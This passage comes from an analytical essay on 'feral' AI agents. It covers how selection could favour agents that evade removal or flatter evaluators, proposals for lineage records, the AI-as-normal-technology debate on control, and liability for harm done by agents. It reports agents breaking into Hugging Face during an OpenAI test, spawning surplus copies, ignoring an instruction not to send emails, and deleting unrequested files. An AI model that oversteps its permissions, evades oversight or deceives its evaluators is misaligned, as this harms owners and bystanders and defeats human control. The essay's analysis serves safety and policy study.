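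Inheritance doesn't have to be perfect for natural selection to work. In the example, evasive copies become more common while they are rare as long as more than about 56% of their offspring inherit the trait (0.5 divided by 0.9). If 80% inherit it and the rest become ordinary, the evasive share reaches about 23% after ten rounds and levels off at 55%. Agents that can write down what worked might pass on the trait much more reliably, and they could also invent new ways to hide without waiting for a lucky mutation.

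The way defenders remove agents also affects which traits are selected. In July 2026, an outside process apparently ended a large share of the Hugging Face attackers' runs at once. If it did so regardless of how well each agent was hiding, evasive agents gained no advantage. They also gain none when a company turns off the servers that a closed model depends on. Searching for suspicious behavior and deleting the agents found is more likely to leave the best hiders behind.

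Feral agents might start out docile. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because they still have traits that people bred into their ancestors. Feral AI would similarly start with whatever its developers had trained into it. That might make the early generations easier to deal with, but it would offer less protection once efforts to remove the agents had begun to favor those that were better at evading removal. Anyone who releases such agents on purpose could also train the docility out first.

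### AIs that design their successors

Most of this reasoning comes from biology, where mutations are small and random. An AI that designs its successor could instead change almost everything in one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces mutation with a branching tree of possible programs. Each AI proposes successors, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it to produce successors of its own.

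In biology, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that average fitness never falls if there is no mutation. Harris finds no such guarantee for self-designing AI. Every program might design a slightly worse one, and fitness could decline to zero. What matters in the long run is how well a program's whole line of descendants does, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent":

λ = (F₁ × F₂ × … × F_t)^(1/t), for very large t

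Here F₁ is the average fitness of the line in its first generation, F₂ in its second, and so on. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. A's line is larger for two generations, but B's overtakes it in the third, by 4 to 3, and keeps doubling. B's lineage exponent is 2 and A's is 1, but a company that judged only the current generation would pick A.

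Harris's main result is that fitness converges to the highest value the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least a small fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy keeps reproducing the same design, so later changes can't erase a good design. The line with the highest fitness then outgrows all the others.

This may not be good news, because fitness is only what people reward. Harris shows that if an AI gains computing power partly by being useful and partly by misleading the people who judge it, and the two effects add together, evolution will select for both. Suppose an honest design has a fitness of 8, and an equally capable one has a fitness of 9 because it also flatters its evaluators. If both designs are locked and the flattering design starts with 1% of the population, it will have about half after 39 generations.

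So deception could evolve under controlled breeding, even with people in charge of every copy. This supports Müller and colleagues' view better than the analogy with cattle does, and it answers Boudry's objection that a deceptive model has nothing to gain. If evaluators decide which models have successors, fooling them affects reproduction. But the theory leaves out communication between AIs and doesn't let them adapt to how people behave. It also treats an AI's gain from deception as fixed, although evaluators might get better at spotting it.

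Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for flattery, but a test can also measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the ones that score best. If the scoring is wrong, generating more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behavior faster, while their scores keep improving. In the model, a population does best when the share of its members choosing an action equals the chance that the action succeeds. If that chance is 70% but the evaluator rewards a share of 50%, the population grows about 8% less per generation than it could, however many variants it tries. The July agents tried to fool a scorer that they only imagined, which also suggests that replacing human judges with automatic ones doesn't remove the incentive to deceive.

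### Restricting replication and recording lineages

In their PNAS abstract (The Living Library), Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. According to *Evolving AI* (2026), a summary of their paper, they also want evolving systems to run only in isolation until people have tested and understood them. The summary raises the worry that a system prone to deception might behave well until its release. Isolation has also failed in practice, as OpenAI found in July.

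Rana and Singh base a record-keeping rule on the idea of genetic material. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools, merged models, the models that score behavior in training, and adapters (small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves). Releases would also have to meet fixed limits. No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, every variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and the developer would have to confirm by testing beforehand that the agent accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

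Such records would be most useful after something went wrong. If an agent had a dangerous tool or a misleading note, its developer could look up every other agent that had inherited it and remove them all at once. This would leave less opportunity for selection than hunting for them one at a time. Keeping records would also encourage developers to delete an agent's notes and tools along with the agent, which might have prevented the later break-in at OpenAI that relied on leftover material.

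However, records only help with inheritance that somebody can see. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent passed on its accounts through a public post, which a pedigree record would not have listed. Always-on agents would also produce an enormous number of entries, because they edit their memories as they work. Those memories are also full of their owners' private information. A developer could perhaps record only changes that affect what an agent can reach or start, such as new tools, credentials and instructions to launch other agents.

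People who alter downloaded models at home could ignore all of these rules. Rana and Singh's limit on obtaining cloud computing looks easier to enforce on them than the record-keeping, because companies that rent out powerful chips could check who is renting them. That check would miss agents that break into other people's machines. Boudry thinks it will be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI will cause trouble.

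## The argument that agents remain an ordinary technology

Feral AI would be AI that nobody was using. With a conventional technology, people choose its purpose and decide how many units there will be. They can also trace each unit to an owner, stop or recall it, and hold someone liable for the harm it does. Cars and nuclear power plants both meet all five conditions, so a conventional technology can still be dangerous.

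| What people can do | With a car | With an AI agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose its purpose | The driver picks the destination | Usually, though agents taking a test for OpenAI broke into another company |
| Decide how many exist | Factories build what they expect to sell | Usually, though some agents started more copies of themselves than a job needed |
| Trace each one to an owner | License plates and registration | Easily for a paying customer's agent, but Hugging Face couldn't identify its intruders |
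| Stop or recall it | Brakes and safety recalls | On a company's own servers, but not once people have downloaded the weights |
| Hold someone liable | The driver, the owner or the maker, usually with insurance | Sometimes |

Most agents in use today meet the first four conditions most of the time. The exceptions may be early defects that manufacturers and regulators will eventually fix, as they did with the bad brakes of early cars, or they may become more common as agents improve.

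### Slow adoption

The best-known argument for the optimistic answer is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without needing drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects.

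The argument starts with the time it takes for a better AI model to change society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations rearrange their work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

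In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. The guide adds that "deployment is not diffusion": a company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day.

Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this argument well. Driverless taxis took over two decades to develop and are still rare, and activity on Moltbook collapsed after its launch. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

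Adoption has been much faster in software. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption mainly where errors have serious consequences. They could reply that software is different because programmers can test code easily and undo most mistakes.

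That prediction depends on people demanding proof before they hand over anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it a bigger job. Hospitals do work roughly like this, because doctors face malpractice suits and regulators check medical devices. But many people gave OpenClaw agents access to their email and files without waiting for evidence that the program was reliable. (Kapoor and Narayanan have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, as the Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports.)

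Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that does harm before anyone adopts it. The guide's central claim is that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model with no customers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that they paid too little attention to development and testing. The concession is large because the whole argument about speed limits concerns what happens after a model leaves the laboratory.

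### Capability and power

Ngo's version of the second species argument reasons from greater intelligence to control of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this inference, arguing that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have it because of their tools. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. They see AI as another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

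In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, and that human help barely improves a chess program's play. But they think few important tasks are like chess. They make two testable predictions: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Tests in which a chatbot persuades someone to give a £20 bonus to charity are weak evidence against the second prediction, because people often give to charity anyway.

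Scott Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *AI as Normal Technology* that this misses their point, which is about expert teams with good data and software. They think such teams already achieve most of the accuracy that is possible, because so much of politics is chance. This could well be true of elections, but it is less obvious for a month-long persuasion campaign, where a machine could try to persuade thousands of people at once and would need only a few to agree.

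Hacking is the clearest counterexample. The July agents got into Hugging Face's servers without any authority there and without persuading anyone, so their skill alone gave them power. Kapoor and Narayanan now think that hacking has unusual properties that let agents do it autonomously, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at it. They want defenses against each specific danger, including biological weapons and military AI, and reject the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. The distinction between capability and power therefore still holds, but how much protection it offers depends on the field. It offers more in drug design, where an agent still needs a laboratory and a clinical trial, than in hacking, where finding a flaw in a server may be enough.

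In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, another critic thinks that "normal" is the wrong word for what Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect. The critic points out that when machines replaced muscle, people could turn to work that needed brains, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace brains. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers now watch over assembly lines. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) add that the industry has chosen to build AI that replaces people, and could put more effort into AI that works with them. People could do what both answers describe, but they may not, because a company that supervises less can often work faster.

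### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods from engineering and computer security. They don't expect to make AI reliably well-intentioned, and they don't want a person to approve every step, because they think the person would end up approving steps without checking them. Under their approach, an agent should have access only to what its job requires. Monitoring software should stop it when it crosses a limit, a fault should leave it in a safe state, and people should be able to reverse what it does. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can monitor the more capable ones. They also consider deception an engineering problem, since developers can examine the inside of a model and the model can't do the same to them.

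"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more research can't show that its risk is zero. The paper therefore favors research and general resilience over drastic restrictions. But studying misalignment may increase the risk in a way that measuring an asteroid doesn't, because AI companies mostly learn about it by building more capable models.

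Kapoor and Narayanan have become less confident in control. In 2025 they wrote in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In September 2026 they wrote that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will stay possible only with enough investment. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think an extra dollar does more good spent on control than on alignment.

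The attack supports them on that last point, because OpenAI did not need to understand the agents' motives to isolate them better. However, adding safeguards helps less when they share a weakness. If three independent safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous actions, only one action in a thousand gets past all of them. But if all three send their alerts to the same employee, who dismisses one alert in ten, at least one dangerous action in ten gets through. This is roughly how OpenAI missed its chance in June.

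In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected markets and regulators to give companies a motive for safety. Their example was driverless cars, where the careful company, Waymo, had prospered while Cruise and Uber's driverless unit had failed. The example became stronger in 2026, when California ordered even Waymo's cars off its freeways, but no regulator was in a position to stop OpenAI's tests.

They also explain why social media turned out worse than cars. After a crash, investigators can usually find which company's product failed, but harm from a social media feed is hard to attribute to anyone. An agent that logs in under its user's name is more like a car in this respect, but one that uses stolen passwords and invented names is harder to trace than any social media feed.

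### Whether progress could break the pattern

In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is right "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. Alexander considers this the main point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because they think the obstacles to using AI lie outside the technology. A program can't speed up a drug trial or rewrite a hospital's rules by redesigning itself. They grant in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

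The best evidence so far comes from a report on Anthropic by METR. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic's test scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. By those figures, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without the help, so AI made its work about 1.7 times as fast. METR stressed that its estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

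A speedup of 1.7 times fits the essay's prediction that AI's role in its own development will grow gradually. But if that process did run away, obstacles outside the laboratory would slow it least in hacking, where agents have already caused trouble.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support their view that change will be continuous. Agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair reading of that year, but it is less reassuring about later ones. There was a warning partly because the agents were incompetent, and companies are working to make them more competent. Cotra fears for this reason that the next warning won't be so clear.

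### Libraries, markets and agents that act

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) argues that the debate starts from a mistake about what large models are. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A market price compresses the decisions of millions of buyers and sellers into one number, and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly compresses a huge body of human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

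AI can still be important on this view, since print helped bring about the French Revolution. But different questions matter, and Farrell and colleagues ask who will profit from other people's writing and whether the models will make culture more uniform. The models might do so because they are most accurate about what is most common in their training data.

Their account fits chatbots better than agents. They describe intelligent agents as able to perceive and act on a changing world, revise their understanding of it in light of new evidence, and form new goals. They allow that some future AI might do this, but argue that language models are no more agents of this kind than library catalogs are. In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

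The July agents fit much of that description, although their final goal came from the test, so "self-motivated" would still be an exaggeration. Farrell and colleagues could also say that the scaffold acted and the model only supplied text. This is true, but it doesn't reduce the harm to Hugging Face, and a library catalog connected to a command line would not have caused that harm.

Bureaucracies are a better comparison than libraries. A tax office acts on the world and can harm people, although it has no mind of its own and even if none of its employees wanted the result. The July agents, with their assignments and vetoes, looked a lot like an office. But unlike officials, who may call a journalist, hardly any of the agents considered telling a human.

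Farrell and colleagues also point out that societies developed rules and institutions to manage earlier technologies of this kind. Print eventually got editors and libel laws, and banks got deposit insurance, but only because people fought for them. For agents, the equivalent would be rules about who pays when something goes wrong.

### Who pays for a deleted folder

Suppose a woman runs an always-on agent on her laptop. The agent's scaffold is free, open-source software written by volunteers, and she pays a company for access to its model. She tells the agent to free up some storage. It deletes a folder that a neighbor had shared with her, which held the only copies of his family photographs. She never asked it to delete that folder, the company didn't know the folder existed, and the volunteers made no money from the software.

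The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, because only a person can be an agent in the legal sense. If a human employee had deleted the photographs while doing the job, the employer would normally have to pay, even if the employer had been careful. No settled rule of this kind exists for software, so the neighbor would probably have to show that the woman was negligent, for example because she let the agent delete shared files without asking her.

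An agent can cause trouble even when its owner has been careful. The design researcher Don Norman set up agents to sort his email and draft replies, and told them not to send the drafts. According to Norman, in *Beyond Human Categories*, they sent the replies anyway and agreed to things he didn't want to do. He shut them down after puzzled friends complained. He might have fared worse under contract law than under negligence law, because in nearly every American state software can form a binding contract that no person has looked at. A stranger who had relied on one of those emails might have had a claim.

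The neighbor could instead sue the company behind the model under product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof that they were careless. In the United States this is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida let such claims go forward against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025. The neighbor would still have to show that the model was defective, and a mistake alone might not prove that, since every model makes them.

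The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly includes software and AI and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers the loss of personal data, so the photographs would count. If the technology is too complicated for the neighbor to prove a defect, a court can presume one if it seems likely. Volunteers who give software away outside any business are exempt. The model company isn't, but it could argue that its model was fine and that the trouble came from the combination of model, scaffold and permissions, which nobody sold and the woman put together herself.

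The directive also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as damage to reputation. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that shared libelous claims with other agents. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so the victim would have to rely on defamation law, which usually depends on what a person knew or should have known.

Rules written for AI are mostly meant to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and it allows large fines, but the neighbor would get none of the money. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The United States has no general federal law on the subject. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused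 the harm autonomously. This removes one defense but doesn't determine how the woman and the company should divide the cost.

Several proposals were before Congress in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would make AI developers publish safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents and undergo audits. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn their AI off quickly. The Kill Switch Act would help with the fourth condition in the table, stopping an agent, but not with the fifth.

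Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That rule fits the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself. It fits the neighbor's case less well, because the AI company couldn't see what access the woman had given the agent. But only the company could make a million agents ask before they delete anything. A reasonable arrangement might work like car insurance, with the woman's insurer paying the neighbor at once and then trying to recover the money from the company if the model was to blame.

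The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, may also be hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer. It is aimed at people who intentionally enter a system without authorization, and the agent's owner may not have intended that. Pattison and colleagues discuss an older remedy, trespass to chattels, which protects property from interference. eBay used it successfully in 2000 against a company whose program accounted for about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. But Intel lost a similar case over mass emails to its employees, because the emails hadn't damaged its servers. So a website whose owner objects to an agent's visits but can't show they did any harm would struggle to win this way.

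### An agent with no known owner

All of these claims need a defendant. According to the forensic software company Elcomsoft, Hugging Face didn't know which model had driven the agent or who was operating it when it announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI supplied the answers five days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI itself found out only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. Hugging Face got its answer because OpenAI, a large company, checked its own records and admitted its role.

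A copy of an open-weight model on a hijacked server would have no such company behind it. The person who released it might be liable, if anyone could find them. The owner of the server would be another victim. The agent can't be sued, and it would not legally own the money in any cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Victims would get nothing under the usual rules. The new EU directive allows but does not require countries to set up compensation schemes for them.

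Lawmakers have faced similar problems with conventional technologies. EU countries already require a fund that compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers, and abandoned oil wells go on leaking after their owners have gone bankrupt. Those cars and wells are still conventional technology, so a missing owner is not enough to put an agent in a different category. An agent that kept obtaining its own resources and making copies of itself would belong in one, because a compensation fund can cover a steady number of accidents but not a source of accidents that multiplies.

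### Norman's third category

Norman thinks both sides are using the wrong categories. He describes AI as both knowledgeable and naive, a specialist in everything and so also a generalist, and not a product of biological evolution. He sees little sense in asking whether it is conscious or has morals, since scientists can't explain those things even in people. He suggests seeing AI as part of "distributed cognition", the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's idea that thinking happens across a group of people and their tools.

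His own essay shows how hard the old categories are to give up, since he writes that he "murdered" the agents after the trouble with his email. Distributed cognition also explains how work gets done better than it explains who is responsible for it. If the thinking that led to the photographs being deleted was spread over a woman, a model, a scaffold and a shared folder, the neighbor still has to seek payment from someone.

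Courts have long treated animals as a category between people and tools. In the common law, the keeper of a wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was. A dog's owner is traditionally liable without proof of carelessness only after learning that the dog is dangerous, although many American states are now stricter. An agent with a short list of harmless tools might be treated like one of Boudry's poodles, and one with unrestricted use of a computer like one of his wolves. Even under the rule for dogs, Norman could not have claimed ignorance the second time his agents sent an email. A court could apply such rules without deciding whether agents think, provided that each agent still had a keeper.
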